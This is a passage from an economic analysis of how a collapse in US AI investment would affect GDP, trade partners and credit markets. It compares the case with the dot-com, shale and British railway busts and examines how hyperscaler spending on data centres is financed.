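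Knightley also subtracts exports from imports before making the adjustment, which is reasonable because counting only imports would subtract some chips twice. According to Epoch AI, many chips enter the United States from Asia, leave for server assembly in Mexico, and come back at a much higher value.

For 2026, 0.7 or 0.8 points looks like the upper end for a typical quarter. The lower end could be close to zero, because Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds the contributions of AI investment and AI imports about equal in the third quarter. These estimates are much less certain than the gross figures.

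### A 20% fall after imports

The effect of a bust is easier to calculate than the net contribution, because it depends only on the size of the cut, the share that falls on imports, and the size of the economy. If companies spent $1.5 trillion a year on equipment and software, slightly more than in late 2025, and then cut that by 20%, spending would fall by $300 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts US AI investment at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, which implies a US GDP of about $32 trillion.

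| Share of the cut that falls on imports | Loss of imports | Loss of US output | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 billion | 0.9% |
| Half | $150 billion | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| Three quarters | $225 billion | $75 billion | 0.2% |

A $300 billion cut is slightly more than half of Goldman's $581 billion figure for all US AI investment. The table therefore roughly describes a year in which companies halve their AI spending and leave other technology spending unchanged.

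The realistic loss probably lies between the bottom two rows. Imported computing equipment makes up 55–70% of the cost of a data centre, according to figures CCIA cites. Imports' share of the lost spending would be higher if companies kept their half-finished buildings but cancelled the servers, and lower if the cuts extended to ordinary software. If US AI investment disappeared entirely and imports made up 55–70% of it, the direct loss would be between 0.5% and 0.8% of GDP.

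Imports also reduce the effect of AI spending swinging from a 20% rise to a 20% fall, which would otherwise lower GDP growth by 1.8 points. If half of the change in spending is on imports, the drop is 0.9 points, and if three quarters is, the drop is about 0.45. Either would be noticeable in an economy growing at 2%, but neither would be enough to stop growth.

The hyperscalers' announced spending also includes projects outside the United States. Goldman estimated that the $794 billion analysts expected them to spend in 2026 overstated US AI investment by about $200 billion. An announced cut of $100 billion would therefore fall partly on projects abroad.

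Nvidia's missing exports make the loss larger than the table shows. If a fifth of the $225 billion import bill in the bottom row were the profit of American chip designers, the United States would lose another $45 billion of income, raising the total loss from $75 billion to $120 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. The one-fifth is only an illustration, and chip designers might lose more because a collapse in orders would probably force them to cut prices. Most of the extra loss would not appear in measured GDP, just as most of the earlier gain did not.

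Imports therefore considerably weaken Jefferies' warning about lost investment. A cut equal to almost 1% of GDP before subtracting imports would directly reduce US GDP by a quarter to a half of that amount.

### Taiwan, Korea and Mexico

Foreign suppliers would lose the other half to three quarters of the spending. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) that products used to build and run AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Imports of these products rose 73% over those two years, while all other imports rose 3%. He calculated that the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the boom.

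Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 customs codes by how relevant each product was to AI. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports that 645 codes were rated highly relevant, including those for processors, cooling systems, electrical gear and refined copper. The list includes goods that a narrow list of chips would miss, but also copper that ends up in houses and cars. The 23% is best read as the share of imports made up of the kinds of goods AI builders buy. The sharp divergence from other imports since early 2024 is better evidence that AI is behind the growth, although lower tariffs also favoured these products, which faced an effective rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods.

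Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of the AI-related imports. If they bore the same shares of the $225 billion loss in the bottom row of the table, each would lose roughly $56 billion of sales. Mexico's loss of output would be much smaller than its loss of sales, because the servers it exports contain expensive imported chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced of those chips, so it would also lose business whenever an American company cancelled an order for Mexican servers.

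Fiori and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier technology booms. Using US data from 1993 to 2019, they identified periods when progress in capital goods led companies to invest more, then measured how GDP in other countries changed over the following year. Taiwan and South Korea gained more than their total trade with the United States would suggest. Mexico gained about as much, while Canada, which trades heavily with the United States but makes fewer of these goods, gained only modestly. Applying these results to a bust assumes that the effects are equally strong in reverse, which might not be true in a sudden collapse.

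Hatzius likewise said that much US AI investment adds to Taiwanese and Korean GDP. That is true of chip manufacturing, but Taiwan's statisticians count only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese companies, so Nvidia's margin is missing from both Taiwanese and US GDP.

### Spending and income outside the calculation

All these figures cover only the first purchase. If a developer abandons a data centre in Texas, the builders and electricians lose wages and then spend less in local shops and restaurants, so the total US loss could be larger than the direct one. Cancelling a server order has much less of this effect in the United States, because the people who would have assembled the servers live elsewhere. Cutting a dollar from construction would therefore probably hurt the US economy more than cutting a dollar from servers, even though most of the money goes to servers.

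Share prices respond to expected profits, wherever the factories are. Nvidia made around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and investors value the company assuming such profits will continue. If orders collapsed, American shareholders could lose far more than the value of the cancelled servers, and might cut their spending on things made in the United States. Morningstar counts the extra consumption from higher share prices as a benefit of the boom on top of its 0.4 points.

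## What earlier investment busts did to the economy

Cancelled orders would directly cost the United States well under 1% of GDP, but a bust also hurts the economy through jobs, credit and share prices. Past busts are the best evidence of the total damage, which has varied a lot.

| | Size of the boom | Main sources of money | Made at home | Central bank | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
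| US technology and telecom, to 2000 | About 2% of GDP | Profits, shares and heavy telecom debt | Probably much more than today | Cut rates sharply | Mild recession, long jobs slump |
| US shale oil, to 2014 | About 1% | Bonds and bank loans | Mostly | Kept rates near zero | No national recession |
| British railways, to 1847 | About 7% | Part-paid shares | Nearly all | Raised rates | Financial crisis |

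The two American figures come from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The railway figure is an estimate by Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota, which the financial historian Edward Chancellor cites in his part of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026).

### The dot-com and telecom bust

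Between 1995 and 2000, American companies raised their real investment in computers, software and communications equipment by about 24% a year. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, by Mark Doms of the San Francisco Fed, attributes most of this growth to falling technology prices. But in 1999 and 2000, companies bought more than falling prices could explain, most clearly telecom companies and internet start-ups.

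Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, just as fibre optics and mobile networks were improving quickly. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom and bust make sense only in light of these changes, which made the size of the future market very uncertain. Forecasts of demand were badly wrong. Telecom companies justified new cable by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown more than twelvefold in a year, so a company that built for it would have had about six times the capacity it needed after twelve months.

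The telecom industry accumulated over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products, which raised reported sales until the customers defaulted.

Doms's figures show how quickly US spending turned, in current dollars and measured from the end of one year to the end of the next:

| Change in spending | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
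|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | +9.2% | −23.4% | +8.4% | +25.4% |
| Communications equipment | +28.6% | −21.1% | −9.8% | +15.2% |
| Software | +12.2% | −9.6% | +2.5% | +10.6% |
| All three | +16.0% | −16.6% | +0.2% | +15.5% |

Investment in communications equipment fell by 29% over two years. Network companies worldwide cut their capital investment by half, according to Noam, and the industry stabilised only in 2004.

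The 16.6% fall in the whole category is close to the 20% fall used earlier to estimate the damage from an AI bust. Prices were also falling, so the real drop in 2001 was smaller, at 10.7%. Technology investment had added about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in each of the previous three years, but in 2001 it subtracted 0.4, a swing of about 1.15 points before allowing for imports.

GDP growth fell by much more than that, from 4.1% in 2000 to 1.0% in 2001. The swing in technology investment therefore directly accounts for a little over a third of the slowdown. Other causes included high oil prices and the attacks of 11 September. The bust probably also slowed growth indirectly, as laid-off workers and poorer shareholders spent less, but nobody can separate these effects precisely.

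Share prices started falling well before investment did. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and eventually lost almost 80%, while the broader S&P 500 lost about half. At the end of 2000, companies were still spending 16% more on technology than a year earlier.

The recession lasted from March to November 2001, according to *The 2001 Economic Recession*, which Labonte and Makinen (2003) wrote for Congress. *The 2001 recession: how was it different* ranks the fall in GDP among the smallest on record and finds that the recession surprised forecasters. The Federal Reserve model that Doms used would also have missed the fall in technology investment. It implied a 7.9% rise in real terms in 2001, while the data available at the time showed a 7.8% fall.

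Employment suffered much more than GDP. Unemployment rose from about 4% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003, a year and a half after the recession ended. Employers cut about 2.4 million jobs in all.

The Federal Reserve responded quickly. On 11 December 2001 it made its eleventh rate cut of the year (Gongloff, 2001, *Good riddance, 2001*). The cuts lowered its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. Economists call it monetary offset when a central bank uses interest rates to counter a rise or fall in total spending. Bauer, Haltom and Rubio-Ramírez (2005) found that almost all of the fall in output came from business investment, while consumer spending and home building kept growing. Lower interest rates probably helped both a good deal.

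The Fed's interest rate cuts did much less for business investment than for other spending, because a company with too much equipment has little reason to borrow for more. Lansing (2003), in *Growth in the Post-Bubble Economy*, found that GDP had grown at 2.7% a year since the 2001 recession but that business investment had yet to rebound. The Fed had supported other spending while technology companies worked through their excess capacity.

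O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, compared the first eleven quarters of the telecom boom, starting in early 1995, with those of the AI boom, starting in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He judged the growth in equipment investment to be similar. Investment in communications equipment grew by 37% in the telecom boom, while investment in the much broader category of equipment and software grew by 23% in the AI boom, mostly in the first half of 2025. Construction differed much more. Real spending on data centres nearly tripled, while spending on communications buildings rose by only 8% and didn't surge until 1999.

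On that alignment, the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to the end of 1998, more than a year before the telecom boom ended. The comparison is a weak basis for predicting when a bust will come, because moving either starting point changes the answer. Couper and colleagues, for instance, date the start of the telecom boom to 1997.

### Why the shale bust did so little damage

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and American companies cut their spending on new wells by much more than half. Investment fell more steeply than in the dot-com bust, after a boom that Aldasoro and colleagues consider about as large as the AI boom was in mid-2025. Drilling also uses mostly local labour and services, so less of the cut fell on imports than would if companies cancelled orders for servers.

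US GDP nevertheless grew by 2.9% in 2015 and 1.8% in 2016, and unemployment kept falling. If spending on drilling was 1% of GDP and then fell by 60% over two years, the drop would have reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which a growing economy can absorb. Oil-producing areas suffered, and many drilling companies went bankrupt, but their lenders' losses didn't cause a general credit crisis. The Fed, which had expected to raise interest rates several times, raised them only once before December 2016.

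The fall in oil prices that caused the bust also helped everyone who bought fuel, and left motorists with more money for other things. The 2001 bust brought no comparable windfall. An AI bust would fall somewhere in between. AI builders have been bidding up the price of things that other people need, and Chancellor reports that one common type of computer memory cost 172% more in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. After a bust, cheaper memory, electricity and computing would help other companies, but households would notice this much less than cheap petrol.

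Shale is therefore the most reassuring precedent, but it lacked one of the main dangers of an AI bust, a broad fall in the stock market. Oil producers were a modest part of the market in 2014, whereas AI companies now dominate it.

### The British railway crash

In the 1840s British investors put far more into railways, relative to the size of their economy, than Americans are putting into AI. According to *Revolutionary road*, an article comparing investment manias, total British investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847. That eight-percentage-point increase fits well with Odlyzko's estimate that railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income.

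Investors could buy a railway share by paying a tenth of its price upfront. The company demanded the rest as it built the line, so shares looked cheap but left their owners with large bills later. Chancellor describes three competing lines between London and Peterborough and another three between Leeds and Manchester. For the newly authorised railways to earn the 10% that investors expected, the industry's traffic and revenue would have needed to grow at least fivefold in five years.

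Railway shares began falling in 1845 and lost more than 65% in the second half of the decade. Construction kept growing until 1847 because companies had yet to finish their authorised lines and could still demand money from shareholders. As in 2000, share prices fell before investment did, in this case by about two years. This lag is a reason for caution about Jefferies' step from investors' doubts to a sudden collapse in spending.

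The crisis came in 1847. Poor harvests had forced Britain to import grain and pay for it in gold, just as railway companies were calling in their shareholders' savings. To protect its gold reserves, the Bank of England raised its interest rate in steps from 3% to 8%. Merchants and banks failed, and the panic eased only in October, when the government allowed the Bank to exceed the legal limit on issuing banknotes. According to *Revolutionary road*, investment halved and unemployment doubled after the bubble burst, though Britain had no official count of the unemployed at the time.

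Railways were only partly to blame for the crisis, which also involved harvests and grain merchants. But the railway boom was several times the size of today's boom, and the savers who financed it owed money they might not have. The Bank of England was also raising interest rates, because the gold standard forced it to. A modern central bank has much more freedom to cut rates, unless inflation is high.

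### Is the AI boom bigger than the dot-com boom?

Published comparisons of the AI boom with earlier booms contradict each other. Aldasoro and colleagues put it at around 1% of US GDP and half the size of the dot-com boom, as Toby Nangle reported in the Financial Times. Wells, writing for the Richmond Fed, puts the AI boom above the dot-com boom both in dollars and as a share of GDP. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) cites the BIS's June annual report and describes the AI boom as far larger than the spread of railways and the internet.

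Most of the disagreement is about which investment to count. In their historical comparison, Aldasoro and colleagues counted only data centres and factories for computer and electrical equipment as AI investment, but for the dot-com boom they counted all business investment in information-processing equipment and software. If they had counted all technology investment in both periods, the total in mid-2025 would have been 5% of GDP, higher than at the peak in 2000.

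But the recent rise in technology spending is smaller than the one in the 1990s. Spending on equipment and software rose from 4.1% of GDP at the end of 2024 to 4.5% in the third quarter of 2025, while the BIS comparison implies a rise of about two percentage points during the dot-com boom. Spending could still reach a record this time because American companies were already spending heavily on software and computers before ChatGPT.

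The 1% is probably too low, though. No official statistic covers the servers inside data centres, so Aldasoro and colleagues assumed that equipment costs three times as much as construction. They estimated data-centre investment at about 0.5% of GDP, or roughly $150 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the 2025 capital expenditure of the five largest US technology companies at $380 billion, or about 1.2% of US GDP. Some of that was spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI, but smaller companies build data centres too.

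In a July 2026 BIS update, *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated US spending on data centres and technology factories at 0.8% of GDP. That is less than the January figure, even though they describe the spending as rising steeply, so a change in measurement is a likelier explanation than a fall in spending. Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2026 is 1.8% of GDP, but it covers AI investment more broadly.

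If Goldman's figures are roughly right, the AI boom was half the size of the dot-com boom in 2025 and had nearly caught up with it by the end of 2026. Relative to GDP, it is still much smaller than the British railway boom was, so Semafor's word "dwarfed" could be accurate only if it refers to dollar amounts or to another country's railways.

However, the size of a boom alone is not a good guide to the damage when it ends. Aldasoro and colleagues compared six earlier booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. Growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average once a boom ended. The worst slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although the Japanese and Australian booms were several times larger relative to GDP. Part of any such slowdown comes from the method, which compares growth after the boom with growth that the boom had raised.

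BIS publications from the summer of 2026 are gloomier. *The AI investment race* (2026) models companies competing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 50% more than would be efficient, and that larger booms end in deeper busts. The link between booms and busts holds in the model when other conditions stay the same, so it doesn't conflict with the mixed historical record. The BIS annual report, as quoted in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026), lists canals, railways and the dot-com boom as technology booms that ended in "economy-wide recessions". These three cases show that a recession is a serious possibility but not how often such booms end in one, and the list omits shale.

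### What would survive: chips and fibre

Jefferies estimates that AI chips last three to four years and fibre-optic cable lasts about 25. After the telecom bust, the cable stayed in the ground, and O'Trakoun points out that demand eventually caught up with it. If demand for AI takes five years to catch up, most of today's chips may be obsolete by then.

The contrast is real, but comparing chips with fibre sets the shortest-lived part of a data centre against the longest-lived part of a telephone network. Telecom companies also bought switches and other electronics that aged quickly. And by the estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a third of the cost of an AI data centre goes on land, buildings, power, cooling and other items outside the server racks. Suppose that third lasts 25 years, like fibre, and that everything loses value at a steady rate:

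| | Value left after four years |
|---|---|
| Data centre, if servers last four years | 28% |
| Data centre, if servers last six years | 50% |
| Fibre-optic cable | 84% |

Google and Microsoft now assume in their accounts that chips last six years, up from three in 2020, according to Chancellor. Meta assumes five and a half. Chancellor presents the change as a sign of dubious accounting, and a longer lifetime does raise reported profits. The Bank of Italy economists think older chips can keep earning money on less demanding tasks, which would help to justify the longer figure, though they add that extreme heat may wear chips out early. Either way, a data centre would keep much less of its value than fibre, but more than Jefferies' comparison suggests.

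Jefferies' argument leaves out that the short life of chips, though bad for whoever financed them, would probably speed up the recovery. In an industry with a quarter more capacity than it needs and no growth in demand, the excess takes about five years to disappear if 4% of the capacity wears out each year, as with cable that lasts 25 years. If 25% wears out each year, it takes less than one. A real chip glut would last longer because most of the chips would be new, but companies would still need to start buying again within a few years.

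Cheap inference would probably raise demand after a bust, as Jefferies expected and as cheap broadband once did. The Bank of Italy paper cites estimates that AI services reached a billion users in about three years, compared with roughly 15 for the internet, so demand might also catch up faster this time. But more use may not bring more revenue. If the price of inference falls by 80%, sellers have to sell five times as much to earn the same revenue. Users and the companies that built websites gained the most from cheap broadband, and much of that gain came years after the recession. Cheap inference could likewise make an AI bust less wasteful in the long run without making its first year easier.

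### Can a data centre pay for itself in a year?

The Bank of Italy economists have a more direct answer to worries about short-lived chips. They estimate that a data centre recovers its cost in about a year, in which case it hardly matters whether the chips last three years or six. The calculation is for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips:

payback in years = cost ÷ (yearly rent − yearly running costs)

The rack costs $4.5 million to deploy and about $0.2 million a year to run. In October 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave quoted a price equivalent to $6.6 million a year, Amazon charged about the same, and Oracle's price was $10.1 million. At CoreWeave's price the rack pays for itself in eight months. The economists round this up to about a year to allow for overheads and the cost of cloud software, which the calculation leaves out.

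They also assume that customers rent the rack all the time at the full advertised price. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and some chips sit idle or break down. Changing the rent and the time in use gives very different answers:

| Rent, compared with CoreWeave's price | Time rented | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 100% | 8 months |
| Half | 100% | 17 months |
| Half | 70% | 25 months |
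| A quarter | 100% | 37 months |
| A quarter | 70% | 56 months |

The investment would still pay off comfortably if rents halved. But if rents fell to a quarter of the October 2025 price and 30% of the chips' time went unsold, payback would take longer than the three to four years that Jefferies expects the chips to last. These figures exclude interest, which would lengthen payback for companies that borrowed.

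The argument therefore depends on rents, and the rents in the calculation come from a time of shortage. Hardware prices suggest that the shortage continued, as the July BIS study found that US export prices for goods with high AI content had risen markedly over two years. Higher prices help anyone who already owns chips, but they raise the cost of the next data centre. Prices per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge, are harder to interpret. If they fall because each chip can produce more tokens, rents may hold steady, but if they fall because AI companies can't find enough customers, rents will probably fall too.

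Actual revenue also casts some doubt on a one-year payback. The Bank of Italy puts large technology companies' capital expenditure in 2024 at $245 billion. If all of it had gone into data centres rented out to customers, and these had paid for themselves in a year, it would have brought in at least $245 billion of extra annual revenue. The three largest cloud businesses had revenue of about $350 billion over the four quarters to late 2025. Even if that was 25% more than a year earlier, the increase was only about $70 billion. The comparison is rough, since Meta uses its data centres for its own products, Amazon also builds warehouses, and some of the 2024 projects were still unfinished. But the gap is wide, and a payback of two or three years looks more realistic than one year for the spending as a whole.

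The timing of a bust would also matter. A data centre that opened in 2024 and filled up immediately may have covered its cost by then, while one that opens just before rents collapse will have earned almost nothing. On Jefferies' figures, the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, so if rents collapsed at the end of 2026, about two thirds of those two years' spending would be less than a year old.

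## Company accounts and credit markets: could the spending stop suddenly?

If rents for AI chips collapsed, the damage would depend heavily on whether companies stopped building within months or over several years. In January 2026 Jefferies warned of a "sudden" collapse. By early December the four big hyperscalers were on course to spend about 50% more that year than Jefferies had forecast, and they planned to spend even more in 2027. Smaller companies that build data centres with borrowed money were having a much harder time, because lenders were demanding higher interest rates and stricter terms.

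### Spending rose, and so did the doubts

After the third-quarter results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the companies' own spending guidance. The table compares that total with the figures Jefferies gave during the year. The July figures come from *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (ANI, 2026), and the October figures come from *Jefferies警告“2008时刻* (龙), a Chinese summary of a note by Christopher Wood.

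| When | Whose figure | Four hyperscalers' capex in 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Jefferies | $480 billion | Not given |
| July 2026 | Jefferies | $695 billion | $870 billion |
| Early October 2026 | Wood, citing consensus | $723 billion | $993 billion |
| Late October 2026 | The companies | $720–740 billion | More than in 2026 |

The four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, so they passed Jefferies' full-year figure before the end of September. The forecast was outdated almost immediately. *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), a December research note from the bank MUFG, already put five companies' 2026 spending at $602 billion. Early in the new year, the four companies' own guidance came to at least $640 billion, which accounts for almost two thirds of the eventual gap from Jefferies' forecast. Other forecasts were also low, though. The bond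 manager PIMCO also gives about $480 billion as the consensus at the start of the year, and for five companies instead of four.

The top of the guidance range fell by $5 billion in October, but no company had cut spending for lack of customers. Microsoft had lowered its figure because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

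Jefferies did better with its forecast that investors would question the returns. In late June it still found "zero sign of AI capex slowing", according to The Tribune's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle*. On 24 July ANI quoted the bank as writing that the questioning "has now begun", although Wood had already said in February that it had begun. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, after the company reported fast cloud growth but negative cash flow. The January note has held up best in its attention to borrowing, since doubts grew fastest about companies that needed lenders.

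According to the June report, Jefferies feared a "sudden unwillingness to fund these investments", which the circular deals between AI companies would make worse. On this view, managers may want to keep building but find nobody willing to fund them.

### Who pays for the data centres

In November 2025 the Swiss bank UBS, in *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding*, estimated that the big technology companies paid for 80–90% of their planned capex out of operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses bring in. What remains after capex is free cash flow:

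free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex

By Fitzgerald's figures, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow and that it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Alphabet therefore raised more than four times its $9.1 billion shortfall, which looks more like preparation for 2027 than emergency fundraising.

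MUFG's forecast of how companies would pay for data centres worldwide between 2025 and 2028 gives an idea of the other sources:

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1.4 trillion | 48% |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% |
| Other capital | $350 billion | 12% |
| Corporate debt | $200 billion | 7% |
| Securitised credit | $150 billion | 5% |

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Securitised credit means bonds repaid from a pool of rents or loans. MUFG greatly underestimated how much companies would raise through ordinary corporate bonds. In the first nine months of 2026, the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX issued about $254 billion of bonds, more than MUFG expected from all corporate debt in four years. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, a Chinese report by 高, attributes the $254 billion figure to Morgan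 Stanley.

Leasing lets a hyperscaler add data centres without counting their construction as its own capex. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Most of the investment and debt belongs to others, but the construction depends on Meta's promise to pay rent, starting in 2028 and 2029. A tenant does not record a lease as debt until the lease begins.

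Some deals go through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows the money and owns the asset. Oracle was discussing such a deal with the investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs in autumn 2026. According to 董 in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*, outside investors would fund a company that buys chips and leases them to Oracle, so that Oracle would not have to borrow more itself. The Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50–60 billion.

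Many of these deals rest on contracts with the AI laboratories. OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, according to *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, which Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, gave to a US Senate committee. A cloud company can borrow against such a contract to buy the chips. If the laboratory cannot pay, the cloud company still owes the lender.

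### Wood's October argument

In his quarterly report of October 2026, Wood compared this chain of promises to American housing credit before the crisis of 2008. He argued that the hyperscalers were investing on the assumption that their tenants would pay in future, and that this amounted to an unsecured loan to companies that were still losing money. These are his main figures, as 龙 reports them:

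| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of four cloud companies | $0.82 trillion (mid-2025) | $2.34 trillion (mid-2026) |
| Five hyperscalers' leases not yet begun | $152 billion (end of 2023) | $662 billion (February 2026) |
| Five hyperscalers' bond issues | $108 billion (all of 2025) | $229 billion (2026 so far) |
| Four hyperscalers' annual profit | $359 billion (to mid-2025) | $581 billion (to mid-2026) |

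Backlog is contracted revenue that the cloud company has not yet earned. Wood's total covers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, and he attributed about half of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. The lease figure comes from the rating agency Moody's.

Jefferies' analysts estimated that the two laboratories also supplied around 45% of revenue at Google's cloud platform and 25% at Microsoft's Azure in the second quarter of 2026. The bank expected their share at Amazon's cloud business to rise from 6% to between 12% and 18% one quarter later. Rapid cloud growth is therefore weaker evidence of broad demand than it seems. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a very strong quarter, but much of that revenue probably came from one or two customers that Google and its rivals also finance.

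The four hyperscalers' annual profit rose by $222 billion, while their "other non-operating income", mainly paper gains on stakes in private companies, rose by $224 billion. Wood concluded that these gains could explain the whole increase in profit. A hyperscaler invests in a laboratory, the laboratory buys computing from hyperscalers, and the hyperscaler books a profit when the laboratory's valuation rises.

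This probably overstates the effect somewhat. If the profits are after tax and the gains are before it, as is usual, a 21% tax would reduce the gains to about $177 billion, or four fifths of the increase. Operating earnings also grew. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion since the end of 2024, while their debt has risen by $365 billion. Depreciation on the new chips absorbs much of those earnings. So Wood is right that reported profits make the companies look stronger than they are, but the companies did not buy chips with paper gains, so losing those gains would not by itself leave a hyperscaler short of cash.

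### How well the comparison with 2008 works

AI lending has real similarities to lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders then treated millions of mortgages as separate risks and lost money on many of them at once, because house prices fell across the country. AI lenders may be making the same mistake with far fewer borrowers. Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price, told reporters that risk looked spread across different issuers and structures but was increasingly concentrated in a small group of companies that all depend on the same AI cycle. 董 explains that some chip-financing vehicles also use short-term bank loans to finance equipment on leases of 15 to 19 years. They will have to borrow again between 2028 and 2032, even if lenders have lost confidence in AI by then.

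The idea of backlog as an unsecured loan is less convincing. Suppose a cloud company signs a ten-year contract worth $100 billion and spends $50 billion on a data centre for it, but the customer goes bankrupt after paying $20 billion. The cloud company still has $30 billion of its costs to recover, and a data centre it can rent to somebody else. It does not lose the other $80 billion as a bank would, because it never lent that money and no longer has to provide the service. If the next tenant pays half as much, the loss is painful, but a rich company can wait, while one that borrowed the $50 billion can't because it owes interest every quarter. Wood makes the same distinction when he says that neoclouds, specialised AI cloud companies that borrow to rent out chips, are at greater risk.

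The borrowers are also stronger on average. Morgan Stanley put the debt of the better-rated hyperscalers at only 1.3 times their annual earnings, with a median credit rating of AA−. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's count of debt for the AI build-out had passed $680 billion by October 2026, which is about 2% of GDP. In 2008, Americans owed roughly $10 trillion on their homes, or around 70% of GDP.

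Wider definitions narrow that difference. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that the Fed's measure leaves out some private placements. It also notes that the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments outside their balance sheets. That would be an eighth of US GDP, but much of it is orders for future goods rather than borrowed money. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September.

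In 2008 the losses fell heavily on banks with little capital and short-term funding, which had to stop lending to everyone else. Moltzen lists pension funds, insurers and private lenders, as well as banks, among the holders of AI debt. A pension fund that loses money on a data centre becomes poorer but does not usually face a run. It is harder to establish how much banks have lent to private credit funds. Myers West told the senators that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, had warned in May 2026 about this market's lack of transparency. The comparison with 2008 is therefore more useful for understanding how lending might stop than for judging how far the damage would spread.

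### Lenders in the autumn of 2026

Wood became more specific during the year about who would end the boom. In early July, Jefferies expected the cycle to end when investors objected to the lack of returns, not when hyperscalers chose to cut spending, according to News Arena India's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback* (2026). By October, Wood thought the end would come from the credit market rather than the stock market. He compared it to Thailand in 1997, where the boom ended because creditors took notice rather than because productivity was disappointing.

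This strengthens the weakest step in the January warning, from investors' doubts to cancelled projects, because lenders can stop a company's projects if it needs new loans to fund them. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, makes a milder version of the argument: credit may determine the pace of the AI build-out.

The evidence from the autumn partly supports Wood. AI-related debt issues worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back*). The US market for investment-grade bonds, which come from relatively safe borrowers, had no new AI issues in September, although Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds in sterling. Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause and expected a recovery in the fourth quarter. It blamed heavy borrowing earlier in the year, trouble with permits and power,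 and a sharp rise in interest rates.

The largest companies were soon raising money again. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in a single week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Riskier borrowers did not return as quickly. In the market for high-yield bonds and loans, AI companies raised $14 billion in September but only $5 billion in October. All of the $5 billion went to Volta Infrastructure Holdings, at a yield above 11%, according to *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (金融界, 2026).

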